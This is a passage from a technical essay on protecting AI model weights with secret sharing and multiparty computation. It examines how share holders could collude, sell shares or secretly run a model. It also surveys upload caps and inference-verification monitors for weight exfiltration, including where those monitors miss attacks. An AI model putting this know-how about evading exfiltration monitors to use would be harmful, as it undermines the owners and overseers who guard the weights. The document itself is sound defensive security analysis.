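| Local universal composability | 12 | The effect of each party on each other party |

Canetti and Vald motivate the change with an example about anonymity. Either A or B tells C something, and C passes it on to D without revealing the source. The source stays anonymous only if C is trustworthy. In a model with one attacker per party, C's attacker takes part in all of C's conversations even if C is honest, because attackers also deliver messages. C's attacker can therefore match the message to D with the earlier conversation, and the simulator in the ideal world can do the same. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a protocol that relies on an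 incorruptible C from one in which C may be corrupt.

They illustrate the point with two channels, each connecting two senders to one receiver. The ideal channel delivers one message from either sender without revealing which of them sent it. The real channel delivers only sender 1's messages, and stops delivering anything once sender 2 has used it. The receiver therefore knows that any message came from sender 1, so the real channel is not anonymous. But it still counts as a secure realisation of the ideal channel in both Canetti's original framework and the collusion-preserving one.

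The receiver's simulator has access to the traffic from both senders, so it can imitate the real channel by blocking sender 1's message whenever sender 2 has already sent one. In the local framework, however, separate simulators handle the receiver's two lines. The simulator on sender 1's line can't detect whether sender 2 has sent anything, so the imitation fails and the framework correctly rejects the channel.

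The local framework can also express confinement, which means that even misbehaving parties can't leak secrets across a fixed boundary. In the test, one environment on the secret side draws a random bit, and another on the public side tries to guess it after the run. The protocol enforces confinement if the guess is no better than chance. Canetti and Vald prove that if a task enforces confinement, so does every protocol that realises it in their sense. Tests with a single attacker are too strict, because the attacker can carry the bit across the boundary even if the protocol doesn't leak it.

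Canetti and Vald give two general protocols that meet their definition. In one, the players sit in a room and use machines that add, multiply, copy and shuffle numbers in closed boxes. Unlike the earlier ballot-box protocols, it works even if all the players are dishonest. The other is a simplified version of the 2009 mediated protocol. It tolerates attackers who decide during the run whom to corrupt, and it doesn't need perfectly secure channels between the parties and the mediator.

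Few later papers seem to use either framework. The research database MaRDI lists seven publications that cite Canetti and Vald, including work on oblivious transfer and on generating public random numbers, though they may not use its framework. The clearest recent use of the collusion-preserving definition is the protocol without a mediator that Ciampi and colleagues presented at the 2022 Computer Security Foundations Symposium.

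## Why holders of weight shares can collude outside any protocol

A collusion-preserving protocol leaves its participants with whatever means of communication they already had. Those may be all that holders need to steal a model, because the shares are on their own servers and the protocol can't stop the holders from telephoning each other, meeting, or mailing a hard disk.

### Three premises

The argument that no protocol can prevent this theft has three premises:

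1. Anyone who has the shares of an authorised set can compute the weights from them by a public and efficient procedure.
2. Each holder can read its own share.
3. The holders have an outside channel with enough capacity to carry the shares.

An authorised set of holders can therefore recover the weights. In the two-server example, holder A sends 82 to holder B, who adds 55 and gets 37, and they repeat this for every weight. None of the premises is about the protocol's messages, so the conclusion holds for any messages. Even if a designer allows only one valid message at each step or has a mediator re-randomise everything, the holders can still exchange their shares by telephone.

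The first premise holds for every secret-sharing scheme, because an authorised set must be able to recover the secret. The second holds for an ordinary server, whose administrators can read its disks and memory. Special hardware might hide the shares from administrators, and an owner might try to restrict the channels between holders, but both measures lie outside the protocol.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for secret sharing in general. Once enough shareholders send each other their shares, security "completely collapses", and the owner can't prove to a court that they did.

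No one appears to have applied collusion-free or collusion-preserving protocols to secret-shared model weights, so the application here is inferred from the definitions. The nearest proposals are about shared governance, in which several parties must agree before anyone can train or run a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that a model's creator could split each parameter into shares and use MPC. Martic and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, considered MPC too slow for training large networks and proposed giving each party a different part of the model, unencrypted. They studied how much computation one party would need to complete the model from its own part, but parties who combined all their parts would need no such computation.

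### The same theft in the ideal world

The collusion-preserving definition compares a real run with an ideal run in which the attackers have the same outside channel. Applying it to weights requires deciding what the ideal trusted party does with the weights.

Suppose the trusted party gives each holder its share. In the real run, the environment Z carries A's share to B, and B outputs the weights. In the ideal run, the simulators receive the same shares from the trusted party, and Z carries A's share to B's simulator, which also outputs the weights. Z cannot distinguish the two runs, so the protocol counts as secure even though the holders steal the model in both.

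If the trusted party keeps the weights and only answers prompts, the holders in this ideal world have no shares to combine. A protocol that gives them readable shares can't realise that world, because Z can collect both shares of a weight and add them, while the simulators, which have received no shares, could only guess two numbers with the right sum.

Laud and Pankova, in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties*, point out that the collusion-preserving definition rules out threshold secret sharing for this reason. To keep using it, they weakened the definition so that the attackers belong to separate coalitions and Z sees only what one coalition has learnt. Secret sharing then satisfies the definition, provided that no coalition is large enough to reconstruct the secret. But this brings back the non-collusion assumption, because the weaker definition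 assumes that coalitions never pool what they know.

### Secrets that expire

The definition by Lepinski and colleagues lets dishonest players share information after the game, which usually does little harm in a sealed-bid auction. Two bidders who tell each other their bids after the auction has closed may learn something useful for the next one, but they can't change the result. The staff at Maccabi had to keep the bidders apart only until the bidding was over.

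Two holders of weight shares can reconstruct the model by combining their shares. They don't need to coordinate while the service is running, so they can follow the protocol perfectly for three years before they meet. If both kept a backup, they could also meet after the service has closed. To prevent this by isolation, the owner would have to keep the holders, and everyone who ever had access to their disks, apart for as long as the model was worth stealing.

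Model weights differ from the secrets in this literature. Dziembowski and colleagues, for example, propose using their scheme for bids, votes, financial transactions waiting to enter a blockchain, and documents under embargo. The owner wants all of these to become public at some point, so the share holders do harm only by looking too early. The owner of a proprietary model may never want to publish the weights.

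### How much the holders have to send

A model with one trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 44 hours, and a courier with a portable disk might be faster.

Shares are often longer than the weights. If the servers compute with numbers up to 2^64, each additive share has 64 bits, and one holder stores 8 terabytes. Colluding holders can send less than this, because the last 16 binary digits of a sum depend only on the last 16 binary digits of the numbers added. If 16 binary digits are enough to write down a weight, A can send just the last 16 digits of each share, and the total is 2 terabytes again.

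An efficient design may make the transfer far smaller. One of two additive shares is a long list of random numbers, so the owner can give A a seed instead. A seed is a short random number that a public algorithm, called a pseudorandom generator, expands into a long list. Nobody without the seed can tell this list from truly random numbers. The owner expands the seed, subtracts the result from the weights, and sends the difference to B. This saves the owner a 2-terabyte upload and saves A the storage.

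If the seed has 128 bits, A can give away its whole share by sending 16 bytes, or 32 hexadecimal characters, which A can read out over the telephone in less than a minute. B expands the seed and adds the result to its own share to recover the weights. B's share depends on the weights and has no seed, so B would have to send far more data for A to recover the model.

A seed is also short enough to hide in 16 messages of an ordinary protocol. A collusion-free or collusion-preserving protocol would prevent this, but the holders could still share the seed by telephone. If the owner gave both holders full-length shares instead of seeds, they would at least have to transfer terabytes to collude.

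### Shares that holders give away or sell

The holders do not have to agree on anything. If A emails its seed to B, B has everything needed to reconstruct the weights, even though B has followed every rule.

Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky study this kind of disclosure in *MPC with Friends and Foes*. They give the example of BGW, a protocol from the 1980s that protects against t dishonest parties by sharing every input so that t + 1 shares recover it. If the t dishonest parties send all their shares to one honest party, that party can add its own and reconstruct everybody's inputs. The usual definition doesn't count this as a breach of privacy, because it doesn't limit what honest parties learn about each other.

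The honest party could delete the shares it wasn't supposed to get, but Alon and colleagues think reliable deletion may be unrealistic. A dishonest party can hide the information in messages the protocol requires, so the recipient doesn't know what to delete. Someone may also break into the honest party's computer later and find the information. Laud and Pankova add that a company may have to scrub or destroy its storage media to get rid of such data, so an attacker can create a costly liability for the company without learning the data.

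They also describe an attack in which the leaker never learns the secret. Party 1 generates a key, and party 2 uses it to encrypt a secret and sends the ciphertext to party 3, who isn't supposed to be able to decrypt it. If party 1 deliberately chose a weak key, party 3 can decrypt the ciphertext and read the secret.

Alon and colleagues therefore propose a stronger definition. A protocol has (t, h*)-security if t dishonest parties learn nothing beyond their prescribed results, and any h* honest parties also learn nothing more, even if the dishonest parties send them everything they have. Under standard assumptions, m parties can compute every function with this security, and with a guarantee that all honest parties get their results, if and only if 2t + h* < m. With one leaker and one honest recipient, this requires at least four parties.

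Three parties are not enough because a dishonest party, A, can quit partway through and later send B everything it has seen. Alon and colleagues construct a function for which there is always a round where A and B together are much more likely to know the result than B and C together. If A quits in that round, B can learn the result while C does not, although a trusted party would have given it to both or to neither. The limit doesn't apply if a protocol may end without a result.

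A higher reconstruction threshold protects stored weights. If one holder may leak its share and up to two honest holders may pool what they know, reconstruction must require at least four shares. With a threshold of two, one holder could email its share to another, who could then reconstruct the weights. For whole protocols, raising the threshold may not be enough, because Alon and colleagues found protocols that are secure against t + 1 dishonest parties but still let t dishonest parties leak secrets to an honest one. Melissaris, Ravi and Yakoubov (2022), in *Threshold-Optimal MPC With Friends and Foes*, distinguish a weak version of the definition, which considers only what the honest parties see, from a strong version, which also considers what the dishonest parties see, taking the two together.

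Holders might also sell their shares to an outsider, and then they need no channel to each other. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021) imagine a buyer, Trudy, who advertises on the internet and offers every server $100. Trudy gives each server a function that removes identifying marks from its share or encrypts it, and the server submits the result. She has a program that recovers the secret from enough of these results. Bob, who operates one of the servers, reasons that nobody could prove he took part, that he does no damage if he is the only seller, and that he would miss out if many others sold and he didn't.

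Each holder of a share of a model's weights could reason the same way, for a much larger reward. Goyal and colleagues' scheme is meant to make selling risky. An owner who obtains Trudy's functions, her program and the submitted data can, with some probability, identify at least one seller and produce evidence for a judge. A dishonest owner can't fabricate evidence against an honest server.

The scheme has limits that matter for weights. The owner must obtain the submitted data, perhaps through a police seizure or because Trudy was working for the owner all along. The threshold must also be at least four. Most importantly, Goyal and colleagues note that tracing is meaningless if enough servers reconstruct the secret themselves, because they don't need a buyer. Later papers on tracing include *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) and *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*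 (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025).

### Colluders who distrust each other

If A reads its seed to B, B has the model and A gets nothing in return. A might reasonably refuse to go first, and an owner might hope that this mutual distrust stops the two from combining their shares.

But MPC is designed for parties who distrust each other, so colluders can use it too. Dziembowski and colleagues call this an MPC attack. The shareholders enter their shares into their own protocol, which computes what they have agreed to learn about the secret and reveals nothing else to them. For example, two holders could have it output a single layer of the model, or the complete weights encrypted for a buyer who has promised to pay them both. Neither holder sees the other's share, so an owner can't rely on knowledge of someone else's share to prove collusion.

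Dziembowski and colleagues respond by making reconstruction of the secret require a huge number of hash evaluations. One computer can evaluate a hash function very quickly, but two parties evaluating it inside an MPC protocol are extremely slow because the function has no useful algebraic structure. The colluders therefore have to do the work outside MPC, which gives at least one of them a proof of the illegal reconstruction. That colluder can report the others, who then lose a deposit. Nobody can produce a valid proof against a shareholder who stayed honest, even if everyone else conspires.

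Dziembowski and colleagues exclude the case in which one attacker controls enough shareholders to recover the secret. An abstract on the news page of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) states a broader condition, that no large coalition of mutually trusting parties may exist. Two holders owned by the same investor, or run by old friends, might have no reason to report each other.

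A more basic obstacle to using this scheme for model weights is that its security depends on nobody being able to compute on the shared secret inside MPC. The holders of the weight shares must do this to answer every query. An owner could use the scheme to protect a stored backup, but not the shares that the servers use to run the model.

Colluders can also punish those who report them. They pay deposits to each other and forfeit them if they blow the whistle. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) call this smart collusion, after smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that enforce agreements. They prove that no scheme is unconditionally secure against such colluders, even if whistleblowers are anonymous and can identify everyone involved. But they also construct a protocol that withstands colluders whose deposits are about t times as large as its own, where t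 is the number of parties needed to break the system. The owner of a very valuable model would still have to ask for deposits large enough to outweigh what a buyer might offer.

### Running the model for someone else

The holders can profit from a model without reconstructing it. If a customer the owner rejected sends them a prompt, they can split the prompt into shares, run the usual protocol and return the answer. They can do this without anyone learning the weights or sending an incorrect message.

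Running the model together without the owner's permission requires less than stealing the weights, because no share has to leave its server and the holders can use the network on which they already run the model. Hiding the shares from their holders, or making them too large to move, therefore doesn't prevent it by itself. Holders who can copy their own shares could also set up a second group of servers, and the owner would see nothing unusual when monitoring the official ones. The owner can't stop the holders by withholding the random triples that the protocol needs for multiplication, because the triples don't depend on the weights and any computer can prepare them.

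Running the model jointly is as slow without approval as with it. SIGMA is projected to take 115 seconds per token with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 hours. At today's speeds, holders who can read their shares would do better to reconstruct the weights. Unapproved joint use becomes more attractive as the protocols get faster, or if the holders can't read their shares.

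The threshold determines how many holders must take part. In a three-server system like PUMA, any two holders can serve an unapproved customer without telling the third. If every share is necessary, each holder has a veto. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* presents such a veto as the purpose of shared governance, but a veto gives no protection if all the holders agree to collude.

The ideal world again allows the abuse if the trusted party answers every prompt that an authorised set submits. To forbid it, the ideal functionality would have to check that the owner approved each prompt, and the real system would have to stop the holders from skipping this check.

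### Refreshing the shares

The holders could replace their shares regularly, so that stolen ones would soon be useless. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing. In the example, A has 82 and B has 55. They draw a random number, say 30, which A adds and B subtracts. A now has 12 and B has 25, and the sum is still 37. Somebody who copied A's share before the change and B's share after it has 82 and 25, which add up to 107 and wrap to 7 instead of 37.

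Refreshing shares therefore helps against an intruder who breaks into one server in January and another in March, or a former employee with an old backup of a single share. It works only if the intruder never has an authorised set of shares from the same period, doesn't learn the random numbers used to refresh them, and can't find old shares that a holder failed to delete.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, without secret sharing. In its setting, a large group of volunteers train and run a model together, and each computer processes a block of consecutive layers. An attacker with a few computers can't hold all the blocks at once, but might leave and rejoin under new names until it has seen every one.

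To prevent this, neighbouring blocks regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose the first block multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 5, for a product of 30. If the first doubles its factor and the second halves its own, the factors become 12 and 2.5, and the product is still 30. If the first then multiplies its factor by 4 and the second divides its own by 4, they become 48 and 0.625. An attacker who combines the first block's 12 from before this last change with the second block's 0.625 from after it gets 7.5 instead of 30. The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the computers discard each matrix after using it.

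Applying 10,000 such changes left output quality practically unchanged in two models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed inference by 3% and increased graphics memory use by 10%. Long and colleagues also tried to repair mismatched blocks by further training, which took at least 60% of the data needed to train the model from scratch.

Changing the weights can greatly reduce the risk from an attacker who controls few of the computers. Suppose a model has eight blocks, each with four copies, and the attacker controls 1% of the computers. At each reassignment, it has about a 4% chance of getting a particular block. After 100 reassignments, it would have about an 87% chance of having seen all eight. But because the weights change, it needs matching blocks from almost the same moment, and the approximation by Long and colleagues gives a probability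 of about four in a million that it gets them.

These figures assume that the attacker's coalition is far too small to fill every position at once. The changes cancel out across blocks from the same moment, so participants who together held all of those blocks could copy the model. An authorised set of holders of weight shares always has enough to do the same.

Refreshing the shares more often doesn't stop such holders, even if sending the shares takes days. A and B only have to agree to save copies of their shares from the same moment. Those copies will still reconstruct the model, however often the official shares change afterwards. If A's first share was generated from a 16-byte seed, A can keep just the seed and B its first share, and they can still recover the model years later.

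## Limited outside channels and shares too large to move

The holders can steal a model by pooling shares only if they have an outside channel with enough capacity to carry a share. An owner could try to limit that capacity, or make the shares so large that a limited exchange reveals nothing. Cryptographers have worked on large shares since 2007, and AI security researchers have more recently worked on limiting how much data can leave a server.

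### What a partial exchange reveals

Ordinary additive shares do not protect against a partial exchange. The owner splits each weight separately, so if A sends B 1% of its share, B recovers about 1% of the weights. The holders can transfer the rest over months.

They can also settle for a rough copy. Suppose A sends only the first digit of each number in its share, which is half the data. For the weight 37, A holds 82 and sends the 8. B knows that A's number lies between 80 and 89, adds its own 55, and finds that the weight lies between 35 and 44. B can approximate every weight this way.

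Language models tolerate this kind of rounding well. Reducing a trillion weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, report up to 16-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, which would leave 125 gigabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also warns that compression makes theft easier. These figures are for complete models. A holder can round a share, but ordinary compression software can't shrink it, because a share consists of random numbers. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) finds redundancy in the weights of current models, but a single share doesn't contain that redundancy.

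Capping the channel doesn't help if A can regenerate its share from a 16-byte seed, because A can send the seed instead. A channel limited to 1 gigabyte a day carries 16 bytes in about a millisecond. To prevent this, the owner would have to draw full-length shares from real randomness and ensure that no holder ever had a shorter description of them.

### Large shares against viruses

Dziembowski and Pietrzak (2007), in *Intrusion-Resilient Secret Sharing*, made shares artificially large to protect them from viruses. A virus can compute anything on an infected machine, but it may be unable to send out a huge amount of data. In their model, the attacker infects one holder in each round and obtains the result of any function of that holder's share.

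The secret stays hidden, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as the attacker extracts somewhat less data in total than the length of a share and attacks at most k − 1 times. The holders recover the secret by exchanging k short messages.

This scheme doesn't stop colluding holders, however large the shares are, because they can exchange the same k short messages. Its security comes from functions that parties can compute with little communication in k rounds but only with exponentially more in k − 1, and holders who can telephone each other can use as many rounds as they like. Dziembowski and Pietrzak also describe a version in which the owner sends short shares and the holders expand them. This can protect against a virus that arrives after the expansion, but not against a holder who kept the short share.

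### Shares that require a long conversation

To stop the holders themselves from recovering the secret, a scheme must ensure that every method of recovering it requires a lot of communication between them. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and A and B each store a row of eight bits. The secret is 1 if the number of positions where both rows have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. If A's row is 10110010 and B's is 11010110, both have a 1 in three positions (1, 4 and 7), so the secret is 1.

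If A sends its first six bits, B still knows nothing about the secret. B has a 1 in position 7, so the result depends on A's seventh bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. B would have known the answer if it had zeros in both missing positions, which can happen with rows this short but is extremely unlikely when the rows are long and many positions are missing.

Kumar, Meka and Sahai (2019) extended this idea to more holders in *Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing Against Colluding Parties*. In their model, the holders write messages on a public board that holds at most μ bits in total. Any group of up to p holders may pool their full shares to compute a message, and the groups may overlap and change between messages. The scheme is secure if the board's contents for any two secrets are within statistical distance ε, so that even a reader with unlimited computing power can barely tell the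 secrets apart.

The number p must be smaller than the number of holders needed to reconstruct the secret, since a group large enough to reconstruct it could compute it directly. With two holders, both needed, p is 1 and they can communicate only through the board, as if by telephone. With three holders, all needed, p can be 2, so A and B may put their servers in one room while C joins by telephone. According to Kumar and colleagues, no earlier scheme covered even this case. *Bounded Collusion Protocols, Cylinder-Intersection Extractors and Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing* (Kumar, Meka and Zuckerman, 2020) studies such conversations further.

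A colluding holder knows its own share as well as what is on the board. Kumar and colleagues say their techniques extend to a reader who also has an unauthorised set of shares in full. One holder's share adds little to what the board reveals. If B could use its share to tell two possible secrets apart, B could write the answer on the board as one more bit, and everyone else could tell them apart too. A scheme that is secure for μ + 1 bits on the board rules this out.

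The guarantee also covers colluders who distrust each other and run their own MPC protocol, because it limits only how many bits they exchange.

### What these shares cost

The basic scheme of Kumar and colleagues derives the secret from the number of positions where all n rows have a 1. The owner fills n − 1 rows at random and picks the last row so that this count gives the right secret. If each row has m bits, a conversation of up to cm/2^n bits, for some constant c, reveals almost nothing about the secret, even if n − 1 holders pool their rows to produce each message.

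For a general threshold, the owner splits the secret into two pieces, both needed to recover it. The owner shares the first piece with an ordinary threshold scheme and the second with a scheme built from the basic one. A group smaller than the threshold can't recover the first piece, even if its members pool everything they have, and a limited exchange among all the holders reveals nothing about the second piece.

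If an ordinary share has ℓ bits and the secret has k bits, each new share has

ℓ + k · (log n) · (μ + log(1/ε)) · 2^O(p)

bits. The last factor grows exponentially with the size of the groups that may pool their shares. Kumar and colleagues show that a much better dependence on p would be a breakthrough in complexity theory, so this cost is unlikely to disappear soon.

The product of k and μ is a more immediate problem for model weights. A 2-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits, and 1 gigabyte of permitted leakage is 8 billion bits. Multiplying the two gives a size of 16 billion terabytes for each share, even without the other factors.

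An owner could instead encrypt the weights with a 128-bit key and share only the key. The same product is then 128 gigabytes, or 256 terabytes if the holders could exchange 2 terabytes over the years. The holders could store the encrypted weights openly and would learn no part of the model from an exchange below the bound.

Other schemes have shorter shares but assume weaker colluders. Kumar and colleagues mention concurrent work by Srinivasan and Vasudevan that keeps the ratio between secret and share length roughly unchanged, but assumes that each holder leaks a function of its own share that is fixed in advance. *Short Leakage Resilient and Non-malleable Secret Sharing Schemes* describes a similar model, in which the attacker also has an unauthorised set of shares in full. This resembles a holder who receives one message from each accomplice. It doesn't cover a telephone call, in which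 each reply can depend on what the other person has just said.

### Running the model on such shares

The lower bound on conversations applies to honest holders too. If they could answer a prompt by exchanging fewer than μ bits, including the answer, the conversation would reveal something about the weights, because the answer depends on them. The scheme rules this out, so honest holders must exchange more than μ bits before they can give their first answer.

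The amount that colluders can exchange also grows over time, reaching about 1.1 terabytes in three years at 1 gigabyte a day. For μ to cover those three years, the servers must send each other more than 1.1 terabytes before they produce anything.

The servers therefore need a high-bandwidth link while every other channel stays at low bandwidth, and the holders must be unable to use that link for their own messages. In principle, a collusion-preserving protocol can prevent such use, since it adds nothing to the holders' outside channels. But no published system for language models appears to combine such a protocol with leakage-resilient shares, so for now these schemes suit a stored backup better than a running model.

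Shamir's shares would be more convenient, because MPC protocols can already compute on them. But for most thresholds, one bit from each share can be enough to learn the secret. This follows from a result by Guruswami and Wootters that Kumar and colleagues cite.

That attack depends on the number system. For arithmetic modulo a prime, *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) reports that the previous lowest threshold known to withstand any one-bit leak from each share was 66.8% of the holders. *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) lowered it to 48.9%. Both results require a sufficiently large number of holders and assume that each holder's leak depends only on its own share.

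*Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* also covers longer leaks. If the threshold is at least (1/2 + δ)n, the shares withstand leaks of (δ/24) · log₂ n bits each, rounded down. Since δ can be at most 1/2, this formula allows even one bit only if there are at least 2^48 (about 280 trillion) holders.

*Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) presents simple attacks and concludes that larger number ranges and higher thresholds do not necessarily help much. These results matter for devices that leak a little information by accident, but they give no assurance against two or three organisations that can send each other megabytes.

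### Capping what leaves a building

Since the shares are hard to protect against a large exchange, the owner might limit how much data can leave each site. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that weights might be easier to secure than most files because they are so large. If the only wire out of a machine carries 100 gigabytes a day, even an attacker with full control of the machine can't send more than that.

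In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) proposed applying the limit only to unusual traffic. A language model checks how predictable each outgoing text is. Ordinary answers pass, and suspicious ones count against a daily allowance. At 1 gigabyte a day, sending out 2 terabytes of model weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Karvonen notes that compression would shorten this. A copy rounded to 4 bits would take 500 days, and one compressed 16-fold would take 125.

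A cap on all traffic can't be lower than what customers need to receive. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A cap that let all the text through would delay a thief by only about a day. They propose compressing the text so that the owner can lower the cap. A reader commenting on the post estimates that the model and the daily text leaving one data centre are each 1 to 10 terabytes, so the delay is uncertain too.

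A model that runs on shares outputs little text but needs heavy traffic between its servers. At SIGMA's projected speed of 115 seconds per token, one continuous conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model produces about 750 tokens a day, or a few kilobytes of text. The servers have to exchange 58 gigabytes for each token. If the daily 1-gigabyte cap also applied to the link between them, they would produce one token every 58 days.

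The owner would have to exempt that link, which carries more data in three tokens than the whole model takes up (140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight). Capping the remaining channels is therefore useful only if something else keeps the holders from hiding data in this traffic.

Bandwidth caps also appear in security standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes protection that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. A working copy of its *Security Architecture* chapter places model weights in enclaves with limited outbound bandwidth, each within a single facility. Transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. The list of *Open Questions* still includes how high the limit should be.

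In all these proposals, the owner operates the site and uses the cap to stop an intruder. A holder operates its own site, so it could get around a cap by plugging in another cable. To prevent this, the owner would need equipment at the holder's site that the holder could neither bypass nor switch off.

### Checking the answers that leave

Inference verification checks whether the data leaving a server is what the model should have produced, whereas a cap limits how much data leaves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in its answers. A separate server logs every prompt and answer, and the random seed that determines the model's choice of words. An isolated verification server then reruns a random sample of the prompts with the same model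 and seeds.

If computers repeated the calculation exactly, only one answer would be acceptable, as in the collusion-free protocols that force each player's message. But graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. That tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two candidate tokens with final scores of 7.412 and 7.411. The verifier has to accept such harmless mismatches, and an attacker can hide data among them.

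Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is under the recorded seed, given this numerical noise, and flag those below a threshold. An attacker can then avoid detection only by using the few alternatives that remain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data remained. This slows an attacker down more than 200 times, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-positive rate as below 10^-2 in their abstract but as 10^-2 per cent in their list of contributions.

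The proof assumes that the verification server is honest, that nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check, and that the attacker has no other channel. It does not cover timing signals or the physical theft of storage devices.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) raised an alarm at the first token that the token-by-token test classed as dangerous, because Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine evidence over time. This rule triggered an alarm on at least 98% of harmless series of 250 answers, but on none of the attacks that didn't use the seed.

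Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own monitor accumulates evidence over many answers. In simplified form, its score starts at 1, rises after an answer with a suspicious mismatch and falls after one without. The alarm goes off at 200. They choose the steps so that harmless traffic doesn't increase the score on average, which means the probability of such traffic ever triggering the alarm is at most 1/200, or 0.5%. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the normal rate of mismatches, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay comparable to those in the calibration.

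The monitor detected every simulated attack by someone who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can choose mismatches that look harmless. The table gives the results for the highest rate of hidden data the team tested with such an attacker.

| Model | Harmless mismatches, share of tokens | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 answers |
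|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.0474 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.0304 | 0% |

The two models with poor results route each token through only some of their parts, and small numerical differences may change the route. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only four models.

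At 0.03 bits per token, a service that produced 1 terabyte of text a day would leak nearly 1 gigabyte a day, and stealing 2 terabytes would take almost six years. At the same rate, a 128-bit seed would leak in about 4,200 tokens, or about 15 answers of the average length in the experiment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that a leak rate this low may protect most of the weights but not small secrets.

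A verifier could also rerun a holder's part of an MPC protocol. This might be easier, because protocols that compute with whole numbers have no rounding noise, and a holder's messages follow exactly from its share, its random numbers and the messages it has received. But the verifier would need to know that holder's share and random numbers. A single verifier for an authorised set of holders would have the whole model, so each holder would need its own verifier.

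### Disks and unapproved customers

Neither a cap nor a verifier covers a disk that someone carries out by hand. Karvonen assumes perfect physical security when he argues that the weights must leave through the internet connection. That is a reasonable goal for a company guarding its own data centre against thieves, but it is harder to achieve when the suspect is the organisation that employs the guards.

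A cap on outgoing traffic also doesn't stop holders from running the model for an unapproved customer over the permitted link, because a 1,000-token answer adds only about 4 kilobytes. A verifier that reran the computation would find no error.

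## Trusted hardware in place of a mediator

An owner who can't supervise a holder's site might want a device there that the holder can't open or reprogram. In the protocol by Ciampi and colleagues, such devices replace the mediator. Each party gets a hardware token, a small trusted computer with its own memory. The parties communicate by authenticated broadcast, so everyone sees each message and who sent it. Lu, one of the team, gives the full protocol in a doctoral thesis, *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms* (2022), which also discusses how to build the tokens and what happens when they fail.

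### What the tokens do

The protocol assumes that an honest manufacturer puts the same secret keys into every token, that nobody can read or change a token's contents, and that only its owner can use it. Unlike the mediator, the tokens don't need to know in advance what the parties will compute. One party acts as the leader, and a run has three steps:

1. Each party gives its input to its own token. The token encrypts the input and signs it together with the function that the parties want to compute. Every party except the leader broadcasts the result.
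2. The leader passes these messages to the leader's token, which checks the signatures, decrypts the inputs and computes the function. It returns the leader's result and an encrypted result for each of the others, which the leader broadcasts.
3. Each party passes the leader's message to its own token, which decrypts only that party's result.

This takes two rounds of broadcast, far less than the thousands of two-party computations a mediator might have to run.

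The tokens derive all their random numbers from their secret keys and the session number. Once a party has entered its input, its token will sign only one message. This makes the protocol verifiably deterministic, like the 2005 protocol, but it uses the tokens' signatures in place of the envelopes and the unique proofs.

A dishonest party might try one input after another until the encrypted message starts with the bits it wants to send. To prevent this, a token responds only once for each session number. A party might also telephone its decryption key to an accomplice, who could then read all the party's messages on the broadcast channel. The token therefore never reveals the key to its owner.

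A token that stores every used session number will eventually run out of memory. Lu suggests keeping the list outside the token, in a form that exposes any tampering. Alternatively, the token could store a compact summary called a Bloom filter, which sometimes wrongly flags a new number as used. The parties would then have to pick another number, but this wouldn't affect security.

The tokens also get around two of the impossibility results of Lepinski and colleagues. Broadcast is enough once the tokens choose the random numbers, because dishonest players can no longer agree on them beforehand. Private actions become possible because a token shows its owner only one message, and the owner can't compare it with the messages that other choices would have produced. Poker players can therefore exchange cards without revealing which ones.

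### Colluding by breaking the protocol

Trusted hardware cannot stop a poker player from broadcasting the words "I have the ace of spades", whereas a mediator would discard the message before anyone read it. With hardware tokens, the other players notice that no token has signed the message and stop the game, but by then the accomplice has read it.

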